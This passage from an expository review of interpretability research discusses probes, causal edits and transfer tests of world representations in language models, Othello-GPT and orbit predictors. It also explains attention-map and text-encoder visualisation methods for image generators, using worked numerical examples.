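which is 0 for always guessing the average location and 1 for perfect predictions. The largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City, where many of the names are obscure. Similar probes scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

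A probe could produce a good world map even if the model encoded only which country a place is in. The probe would learn a position for each country from the training labels and put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might instead encode a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

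They also found a neuron in a smaller Llama-2 model that tracks release dates. Setting its activation to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They used nine random neurons as a comparison. This is some evidence that the model uses its information about dates, though three examples are very few.

Earlier researchers recovered rough maps from text without a large language model. Gurnee and Tegmark cite studies that estimated the relative positions of a few hundred well-known cities from word statistics, with fairly weak correlations. One of these, by Louwerse and Benesh, did the same for Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model trained only on text has no other source for a map, but researchers have yet to measure how much it adds to what a simpler method gets from the same text.

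Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to do this. The floor is the best R² that a simple predictor can reach from limited information, such as the letters of a place name. Those letters can reveal a good deal, since a name that ends in "-shire" is probably in England. The ceiling is the best R² possible from everything the model receives. A probe's score then becomes

(probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

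If the ceiling is 1, Llama-2's score of 0.91 covers 78% of the available range with a floor of 0.60, but only 25% with a floor of 0.88. (Both floors are invented for illustration.) Garg applied such floors to four well-known probing studies, including the work on geography, and reports that some claims held up while the input text largely explained others. For geography, a floor based on the name alone is still lenient, because it ignores which words appear near that name in the training text. The colour study did compare its models with a baseline that uses nearby words, and they beat it only narrowly.

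### A board inside a model of move lists

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text Llama-2 learned from. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this uncertainty by training a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight by eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" does not directly show what the board looks like.

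The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to C3. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was only 0.02%.

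They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for a network with random weights. Probes that were small neural networks had an error of only 1.7% at the best layer. The same type of probe had an error of 26% on the random network, so the low error was not due to the probe alone.

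To test whether Othello-GPT uses the encoded board, researchers picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They repeated this in later layers, which would otherwise draw on unedited information. If the model uses the board, its predicted moves should then be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, judged against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer also had some effect, and suggests that several layers build and use the board together.

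### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white.

Suppose one number in the activation is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. For a black disc, this number is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Both values are about equally common, so a linear probe for "black" cannot use the number. A nonlinear probe can, by combining it with information about whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", the accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%.

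Editing the board also became simpler:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the activation, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Adding this vector at every layer to flip a disc left an average of 0.10 errors, and adding it to remove a disc left 0.02. The first linear probes had failed because the experimenters chose the wrong labels, which illustrates Harding's point that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

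Othello-GPT probably has more than one way of finding legal moves, much as Queloz and Beckmann describe for larger models. Its internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does, because from about the middle of the game it often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few tiles are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors on average.

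Later work has found similar board representations in other models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites results from a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies models trained on more than one set of rules. Directions from probes trained on the classic game could edit the board representation in a variant about as well as directions from the variant's own probes, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

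Othello-GPT comes closer than the image generators to meeting all three of Harding's conditions. Its activations encode the state of the board, and editing that encoding changes the moves it predicts. An edit that inserts a false disc makes the model predict moves that are illegal in the actual game, as we would expect if it were misrepresenting the board. The setting is unusually favourable, though, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a newspaper article does not completely determine the state of the world.

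### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. That is not yet evidence of Newtonian mechanics, because Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately from their shape. Newton's law of gravitation adds the force between two bodies:

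F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model, training it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

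Their more general test, the inductive-bias probe, repeats this with many small invented tasks. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so all lists of moves leading to the same board shared a label. They fine-tuned a model on 100 examples and recorded its predictions for other lists, then repeated this with 99 more sets of labels. A model that generalises by board should give the same answer for two lists that lead to the same board, and fairly often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. They scored each tendency from 0 (no information) to 1.

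On the first score, a transformer already trained on Othello got 0.70 and one that started from random weights got 0.71. On the second, the trained transformer did worse, getting 0.62 compared with the other's 0.84. For four other network designs, training on Othello raised the first score but lowered the second. So learning to predict moves did not make the models consistently better at using the board for something else.

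The models seemed to group boards by their legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one model to write out the whole board, its output was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real board. The correct prediction is the same for any two boards with the same legal moves, so the original training did little to make the model distinguish between them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the tokens for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. The model never fully learned how these positions were arranged in space. Transformers did learn Newtonian models when training choices favoured smoothness in space and reliance on recent positions. The original failure still shows that almost perfect predictions are not evidence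 that a model has learned Newton's law.

### How a successful probe and a failed transfer test can both be right

A probe tests whether the activations contain certain information. A transfer test shows which information a model relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. The information found by the two tests can differ. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is 5 if a certain move is legal and −5 if not, while b is 0.1 if a certain disc belongs to the current player and −0.1 if it belongs to the opponent. A probe trained on enough examples can read b perfectly. If later layers use b, editing it will also change the predicted moves.

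Now suppose that an experimenter fine-tunes the model to output +1 for the player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's. In the few training examples, the move happens to be legal whenever the disc is the player's own. Two rules fit equally well:

y = 0.2a  or  y = 10b

Training usually produces something close to the first, because it requires much smaller weights. The model then gives the wrong answer on a board where the move is legal but the disc is the opponent's, although b contains the right answer.

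Something like this may explain the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues trained their own models, so the two sets of experiments do not describe exactly the same network, but their results are compatible. Editing the board representation shows that Othello-GPT uses it to predict moves, while the transfer test shows that similar models do not readily use theirs for other tasks. Harding's account allows for this because it defines representation relative to a task. The orbit model differs because its information about positions seems to have been poor in the first place.

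### How models know the spelling of a token

Text-only models also never see how their tokens are spelled, yet LLaMA3-8B spelled most tokens correctly in a test by Hiraoka and Inui. They found that later layers have to reconstruct the spelling because the table of token vectors does not contain all of it, especially after the first letter. Training text contains spelled-out words and many indirect clues, such as the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. Sato and Sasano attribute part of the knowledge to the tokenizer, whose merge rules limit which strings can become tokens, and part to links between strings and grammar or meaning. For example, the ending "-ly" is common in adverbs.

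The table of token vectors does contain information about token length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lie roughly on a circle, in order of length. The model needs this information whenever it continues a text with lines of limited width, such as an old email or a court ruling.

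### Where to end a line

In one example, the text has lines of up to 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits. No token gives the line width or the number of characters left.

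Claude 3.5 Haiku starts by estimating the number of characters in the current line. Several attention heads in the first layer track roughly how many tokens have appeared since the last line break. They multiply this by about four, the average number of characters in a token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Together, 11 heads in the two layers predict the character count with an R² of 0.97.

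A linear probe can read the count almost perfectly, but the model stores it along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The curve, formed by the average activations for counts from 1 to 150, lies mostly within six dimensions. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 values distinguishable, and a separate direction for each value would take up 150 dimensions.

The curve also lets attention heads compare the count with the line width, which the model encodes at earlier line breaks. In a simplified version, both are angles on a circle, with 2° for each character. A width of 50 is 100°, and a count of 45 is 90°. If a head rotates the count by 10°, the two angles coincide. The attention score depends on the cosine of the difference, which is then at its maximum of 1. At a count of 20, the difference is 50° and the cosine is 0.64. The same rotation works for a width of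 80, where the maximum comes at a count of 75. Multiplying the count by the width would not work, because a count of 30 on an 80-character line gives a larger product than a count of 45 on a 50-character line, even though the first line has 50 characters left and the second has 5.

Each of these heads uses a different rotation and is most precise over a different range. One head's output cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the sum of several heads' outputs can. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not.

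Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by removing the six dimensions that contain the count. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. In the aluminium example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. These tests are strong evidence that the model uses the count to predict line breaks.

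The researchers also made the model miscount. In files that record changes to program code, the characters "@@" mark where a new count may begin, and some of the counting heads respond to them as they do to a line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium text without changing the length of the line, these heads attended less to the real line break, and the model no longer predicted a new one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs common in code. Harding's error condition requires miscounts like this one.

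*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealised spiral fitted a model's activations fairly well for character counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69), but poorly when the range extended to 300 (R² = 0.18). The spiral seems to hold mainly for line lengths that are common in practice. Removing the count at one layer still raised the error on wide lines, for example from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150.

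### Comparing text models with image models

If text alone can convey how colours are arranged, a language model and an image model might develop similar internal structures. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis by describing images and texts as different projections of one underlying reality, like shadows of the same object. Models that get better at predicting either should therefore converge on a shared statistical model of that reality.

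Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the k pictures with the most similar activations in an image model. For its caption, they found the k captions with the most similar activations in a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two sets:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 2. A picture of a dog has pictures of a wolf and a cat as its nearest neighbours, and its caption's nearest neighbours are the captions for the cat and a bone. The picture and caption share one neighbour out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. The overlap between image and language models rose as the models became more capable.

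Newer tests support part of this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 204 combinations of image and language models and corrects the scores for the agreement expected by chance. Larger models have longer activations, which can raise some similarity scores even when the inputs are unrelated. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained after the correction. Similarity across the whole set of inputs had also seemed to rise with model size, but this trend mostly disappeared. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are close to each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that similarity across the whole set still rises with model size if the activations are prepared as in the original study, and leaves the question open.

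The number of examples also affects the result. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), agreement between image and language models fell when the collection grew from 1,024 examples to millions and k, the number of neighbours compared, stayed small. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable. Agreement between image and language models also stayed stable when k grew with the collection, to 1% of all examples, or 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. Image and language models seem to agree on broad groupings, such as dogs with other animals, much more than on which ten pictures most resemble a given one. Captions omit most of what a picture contains, so a closer match may not be possible with this kind of data.

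### Why similar geometry does not establish shared reference

These scores compare relations among points within each model, and relations alone do not determine what the points stand for. If someone rotated the circle of hues so that every colour word moved to the opposite colour, neighbouring words would still be neighbours. The score detects this mismatch only because the researchers have already paired each picture with its caption, and so supplied the link between the word "red" and red things.

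Matching states can also refer to different things. The fuel gauges of two cars may rise and fall together because their drivers travel and fill up together, but each gauge shows the level in its own tank. Similarly, a text can yield a consistent map of a place that doesn't exist, such as Middle-earth.

A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that the agreement needs a cause, most plausibly the world that people photograph and write about. On a causal theory of meaning, this link to the world may be part of what makes a state refer to something. But the agreement could also come from people's habits of description, since people who had seen the pictures wrote the captions, and similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

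*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes beyond comparing neighbours by matching the internal spaces of language and vision models with a rotation and testing whether the rotated vectors affect the output in both models. A positive result would show that the matched states play similar roles in producing the two networks' outputs, which similarity alone does not show. The states' reference would still depend on something outside the comparison, which on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is whether training selected each state for tracking something in the world.

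## Attention maps and images drawn from internal states

Researchers can turn a generator's internal states into pictures, as well as into numbers through probes and similarity scores. An attention map shows which parts of an image took in information from a given word. Other methods feed the generator a state from inside the text encoder and produce an image from it. Optimising an image until it excites a chosen feature is a related technique, but it belongs with the study of features. Because people find these pictures easy to interpret, they can easily read too much into them.

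### A map for one word

In the cross-attention example from the first section, one image position gave 0.67 of its weight to "square". The weights that all positions give to "square" form a small grid, which roughly maps where that token's information goes. Each head produces a separate grid in every layer and at every step.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these grids into one map per word. Their method, DAAM (short for diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges each grid to the size of the picture and adds them all up:

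D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y)

F_k is one enlarged grid for token k, and the sum runs over all the grids. Tang and colleagues turn the shaded map into an outline by keeping only the pixels whose total is at least a set fraction of the highest total. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

In this invented example for "square", the picture has four regions. Two heads have a separate weight for each region, while a head in a coarser layer has one weight for the top half and one for the bottom half.

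| Region | Head 1 | Head 2 | Coarse head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| top right | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| bottom left | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| bottom right | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The cut-off is 0.4 × 1.57 = 0.63, so the outline covers the whole top half. Without the coarse head, it would cover only the top left. The shape of a map therefore depends partly on how the researchers combine the grids. DAAM treats all heads alike, but *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) addresses this by scoring how strongly each head reacts to a visual concept. Adding up the steps also hides changes during denoising, so *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the maps step by step.

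Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half of them generated from captions with randomly swapped nouns. They outlined the objects by hand and measured intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. The two outlines that gave a Dice coefficient of 0.85 earlier would score 85/115, or 0.74. For common types of object, DAAM scored 64.8% on ordinary captions and 60.8% on the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture scored about 20%, while networks trained to outline objects scored 79% to 84% on the ordinary captions.

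DAAM maps locate objects fairly well. Other kinds of words often have no correct outline, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps. Raters judged the maps for verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". These ratings measure only whether a map looks sensible, and Tang and colleagues concede that a map for "quickly" could also be taken as a map for "running".

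Some errors were also associated with overlap between the maps. Given two things of the same kind, as in "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both in 52% of pictures, compared with 61% for unrelated things. The maps for the two words overlapped by 47% for things of the same kind and 23% for unrelated things, and pictures with a large overlap were usually wrong. The overlap may have caused these errors, but it may also have resulted from them. If the picture contains only one animal, the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" can only fall on that animal.

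Another experiment supports the maps better. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread over much of the scene. Tang and colleagues then kept all the attention weights fixed and changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden". The shed also turned grey or wooden, so the adjective did affect the background. Because the weights were fixed, the differences came from the value vectors that they multiply, so an attention map shows where a token's vector goes but not what it contains.

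### Maps for diffusion transformers

In FLUX, an ordinary attention map can show only words that are in the prompt, and adding a word to the prompt would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) can map words that are not in the prompt. The user chooses some words, such as "cat" and "sky", and T5 turns each into a vector. These concept vectors pass through FLUX alongside the prompt and use the same trained matrices. They receive information from the image and from each other but pass none to the image or the prompt, so the picture stays the same.

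The map comes from the vectors that the attention operation puts out, not from its weights:

φ = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

Here o_x contains the output vectors for the image positions, and o_c contains those for the concepts. A position whose output vector is more similar to the "cat" vector than to the "sky" vector gets a higher value for "cat". Helbling and colleagues average these maps over the last 10 of the 18 layers that keep text and image in separate streams.

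They tested the method on real photographs, adding noise to them before passing them through FLUX. The scores are again intersection over union, in percent.

| Method | Photographs with one main object | Photographs with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention in FLUX | 71.0 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary attention maps in FLUX | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| DAAM in SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| Attention in DINO, an image model that uses no text | 69.4 | not tested |

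DINO's score shows that a method can find the main object in a photograph without using words, so the test with several kinds of object better shows whether a map is specific to its word. DAAM did very badly on that test, although Tang and colleagues designed DAAM for pictures that the model generates itself.

ConceptAttention gives the best outlines, but its concept vectors do not affect the picture, so its maps cannot show how a word shaped it. It works more like a probe, showing that FLUX's image activations contain information about where the cat is in the picture, which meets Harding's information condition. Ordinary attention weights give poorer outlines but help produce the picture.

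### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute over whether attention weights explain anything began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text word by word. After processing a film review, for instance, the network uses attention to weight the words and then predicts whether the review is positive.

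If attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction, they should roughly match the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.3. Jain and Wallace also looked for different weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the network put a high weight on "waste", but the prediction hardly changed with another set of weights that favoured "was". In their view, "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

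In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept Jain and Wallace's results on correlation but not their argument from swapped weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

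They also checked whether the networks needed attention. When every word had equal weight, the score on film reviews fell only from 0.90 to 0.88 (1 is perfect), so swapping the weights on such a task proves little. On a harder task, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. It scored 0.75 with the LSTM's weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with weights from a network trained to make similar predictions while attending to different words. The LSTM's weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter.

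*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to explain a model. If the goal is a faithful ranking of the input words, researchers already have saliency methods designed for that. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), considered the dispute unlikely to end soon.

A saliency map can look convincing merely because it traces the outlines in a picture. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the saliency maps of image classifiers with two randomisation checks, similar to the controls for probes. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and also trained a network on shuffled labels. Some popular methods still produced much the same map, which resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

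### Which objections apply to image generators

The argument from swapped weights is weaker for image generators. A classifier reduces a whole review to one number, which many different weightings can produce, while a generator has to produce thousands of numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that random swaps were much less likely to leave the output unchanged on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method from 2022, reuses a picture's attention weights to keep its layout while the text changes, which is good evidence that the weights help to determine the layout. To find out how much a particular head contributes, researchers have to switch it off.

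The problem of mixed information does carry over to text-to-image models. An LSTM's state at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on that state is not a weight on that word alone. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that encodes each word separately, the correlation between attention and another measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 for film reviews. Text encoders mix words too. In Wang and colleagues' generator, T5 moved the spatial relation into the vector for the second shape, "circle". An attention map for "above" would miss the relation, because it reaches the picture through "circle".

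Weights can also mislead because a token's contribution is its weight times its value. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of (0.1, 0) adds 0.06 to the mixture, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of (2, 0) adds 0.4. The map would still show the first token as three times as important.

Some information doesn't pass through the attention weights between words and image regions. Image positions exchange information with each other, so a word can affect a region even when the weight between them is almost zero. FLUX also feeds a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt into its layers, outside the attention operation.

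Adebayo and colleagues' checks would be easy to apply to ConceptAttention, which can start from an existing photograph. In a copy of FLUX with random weights, the map for "cat" should no longer outline the cat in a photograph. A simpler check is to request a map for "bus" in the same photograph. If that map also outlines the cat, it shows only where the main object is.

### Drawing from a layer of the text encoder

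Attention maps take the text embedding as given, whereas Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, studied how the text encoder builds it up. Normally, the generator receives only the vectors from the encoder's last layer. Toker and colleagues took the vectors from an earlier layer and gave those to the generator instead:

I = Diff(ln(h_l))

I is the picture, h_l contains the vectors from layer l, and ln is the encoder's final normalisation, which rescales each vector. Without this rescaling, the pictures were meaningless. Toker and colleagues generated pictures from every fourth layer, with four starting noises per prompt. They studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP, and Deep Floyd, an open generator that uses T5.

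In Deep Floyd, simple prompts gave correct pictures from earlier layers than complex ones did.

| Prompt | Example | Layers where correct pictures emerged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| one object | "A cow" | 4 to 16 |
| one object with a colour | "A yellow dolphin" | 16 to 20 |
| two objects with colours | "A pink snail and an orange donut" | 20 to 24 |

Pictures from early layers often contained the right things in the wrong relation to each other. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts".

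Well-known animals, such as the kangaroo, appeared as early as layer 8, while less familiar ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. With T5, the pictures for unfamiliar animals first showed some animal, then one from the right broad group, and then the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture was already close to the final one. Toker and colleagues conclude that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually over many layers.

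They also looked at prompts that failed. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. In about 80% of failures on prompts with one coloured object or a simple relation, an earlier layer gave a correct picture but the last layer did not, which may mean that the encoder lost information it had already represented correctly. But each prompt had six earlier layers, and a failure counted towards the 80% if any one of them gave a correct picture. If every layer had an independent 25% chance of a correct picture, at least one of the six would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶). A fairer comparison would give the last layer six more attempts with new starting noise.

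### Drawing from single tokens

*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) used the encoder's last layer but only some of its tokens. The researchers encoded the whole prompt, kept one token's vector, and replaced the others with vectors from a prompt that contained only padding. The generator then made an image from these vectors. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a picture of a pelican.

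Kaplan and colleagues did this with FLUX for 3,891 words and fixed expressions from 1,053 prompts, and a vision-language model judged the pictures. For 89% of these items, FLUX could draw the whole item from a single token, and usually only one or two of the item's tokens were enough on their own. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" was enough. FLUX could not draw most of the remaining items even from all their tokens together.

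They then removed the tokens that did not draw their item. Of the pictures that had matched the prompt before, 98% still did. The share of correct pictures rose from 84.1% to 87.6%, which the paper reports as a 21% reduction in errors. The removed tokens therefore seem mostly redundant. It is less certain that removing them helps, because the same vision-language model selected the tokens and scored the final pictures. Removing the same number of tokens at random would be a useful comparison.

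Words usually had no visible effect on each other's vectors. The revised version of *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a green dog", where "dog" adds nothing green to the picture. This fits Spingarn and colleagues' finding that generators need little context from the encoder. In 11% of cases, however, one item did affect another. With "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produced an image of a pool table.

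To make sure that this influence came from the encoder, Kaplan and colleagues also generated an image from a vector for "pool" that T5 had produced without the rest of the prompt. They counted the table's appearance in the other image as an influence only if it was missing from this one. They then replaced distorted vectors with separately encoded ones, which solved the problem in 85% of 104 prompts where one word had distorted another.

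### How much the generator adds

If an object is missing from a generated image, that is only weak evidence that the vector lacks information about it, because a generator can fail to draw something the vector contains. The clearest example is "tuba", for which FLUX drew a lamp. When Kaplan and colleagues had a language model describe the same vector in words, it correctly described a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece. The words "without" and "7" gave similar results. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55% of items had no token from which the model could draw them. CLIP gathers much of the prompt's information in an end-of-text marker, which the experiment replaces along with the other tokens.

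Another problem with Diffusion Lens is that the generator was trained only on vectors from the last layer. Rescaling gives earlier vectors a suitable size, but they may still differ in other ways from those the generator was trained on. Suppose the encoder has already combined everything in the prompt by layer 12, but because of this mismatch the generator draws each object or colour correctly only 80% of the time. One object would then be correct in 80% of pictures, one coloured object in 64%, and two coloured objects in 41%. Complex prompts would seem to need more layers, even though the encoder had finished them all at the same layer.

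The opposite error is to attribute details to the vector that the generator supplied. A generator is trained to produce a plausible picture from any vector. Suppose a vector at layer 8 contains only "hopping marsupial", and that 80% of the training pictures of such animals show kangaroos and 5% show quokkas. The generator will draw a kangaroo about 80% of the time, whichever of these animals the prompt named. "Kangaroo" then scores 80% and "quokka" 5%, although the vector contains the same information for both prompts. This could explain some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar animals in Toker and colleagues' results.

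Several controls could separate the content of the vector from the habits of the generator:

- Draw from padding vectors alone with the same starting noise. Anything that also appears in these pictures did not come from the vector under test.
- Compare closely related prompts. If "quokka" yields kangaroos at layer 8 as often as "kangaroo" does, the kangaroos are no evidence that the encoder has identified the species.
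- Draw many pictures from the same vector. Details that change with the noise, such as the animal's pose, are probably not in the vector, though details that stay the same could still be a habit.
- Give the same T5 vectors to Deep Floyd and FLUX. Details on which they differ must come from the generators. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have learned the same habits from similar pictures.
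- Train a probe to distinguish kangaroos from quokkas at the same layer, with the usual shuffled labels. If it succeeds where the pictures fail, the information is there in a form that the generator cannot use.

Unusual prompts provide some of this control. A generator is unlikely to draw a yellow dolphin by default, so if the image from layer 16 shows one, that is good evidence that the vectors at that layer contain both the colour and the animal. A black bear is much weaker evidence that they contain "black", because the generator may draw bears black by default.

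Even with these controls, a picture from layer 16 would not meet Harding's use condition, because the generator never receives that layer's vectors in ordinary operation. Kaplan and colleagues' pictures come closer, since FLUX does receive the vector for "lic" whenever someone asks for a pelican. But it normally also receives the vectors for "pe", "an" and the rest of the prompt, and a vector that is sufficient by itself may make little difference when the others are present.

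## Changing internal states to test what the output depends on

Researchers test how much an image generator relies on an internal state by changing that state during an otherwise normal run and comparing the resulting image with one from an undisturbed run.

### Ablation and patching on the two prompts

Ablation removes a state. Activation patching replaces it with the same state from another run. To ablate one attention head with the prompt "red square above blue circle", a researcher would:

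1. Generate a picture from a fixed starting noise.
2. Generate it again from the same noise, but set the head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, at every denoising step.
3. Compare the positions of the shapes, then repeat with other noises and other heads.

If the shapes end up in the wrong places only when this head is missing, the generator needs it to place them. Patching also uses the second prompt:

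1. Run "blue circle above red square" and save the activations at one place in the network.
2. Run "red square above blue circle" from the same noise, overwriting the activations at that place with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the circle is now on top.

One way to score the result is

effect = (m_patched − m_original) / (m_source − m_original)

where m is a measurement of the picture, such as how many pixels the square is above the circle, and the source is the run that supplied the saved activations. If m is 60 in the original picture, −60 in the source picture and −30 after patching, the effect is (−90)/(−120) = 0.75. The patch has moved the picture three quarters of the way to the other arrangement.

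The choice of prompts affects what patching can find. "Above" is the third word in both example prompts. If the encoder gives each word a fixed vector plus a signal for its position, the vector for "above" is the same in both, and patching it changes nothing even if the generator depends on it. "Red square below blue circle" is a better source for this test because only the relation differs. In an encoder that combines information from different words, such as T5, that one change also alters the vectors of other words, and patching them one at a time shows which ones encode the relation.

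Ablation and patching can give different answers. If two heads both pass on the relation, removing either one may have no effect, but patching one might still move the shapes.

Researchers can also intervene on the prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) delete one word at a time with the starting noise fixed, and measure how much each head's attention changes in Stable Diffusion. A large change shows that the head responded to the deletion, but finding out whether the head also changed the picture requires intervening on the head.

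### Tracing knowledge and lettering to particular layers

An early form of patching, called causal tracing, starts by damaging the input, usually by adding random noise to the vectors of some words. The researcher then restores the original activations one place at a time to see where this repairs the output. Meng and colleagues used the method in 2022 to locate facts in language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They found that information about attributes such as style and colour was spread over many parts of the U-Net but concentrated in one early layer of the CLIP text encoder.

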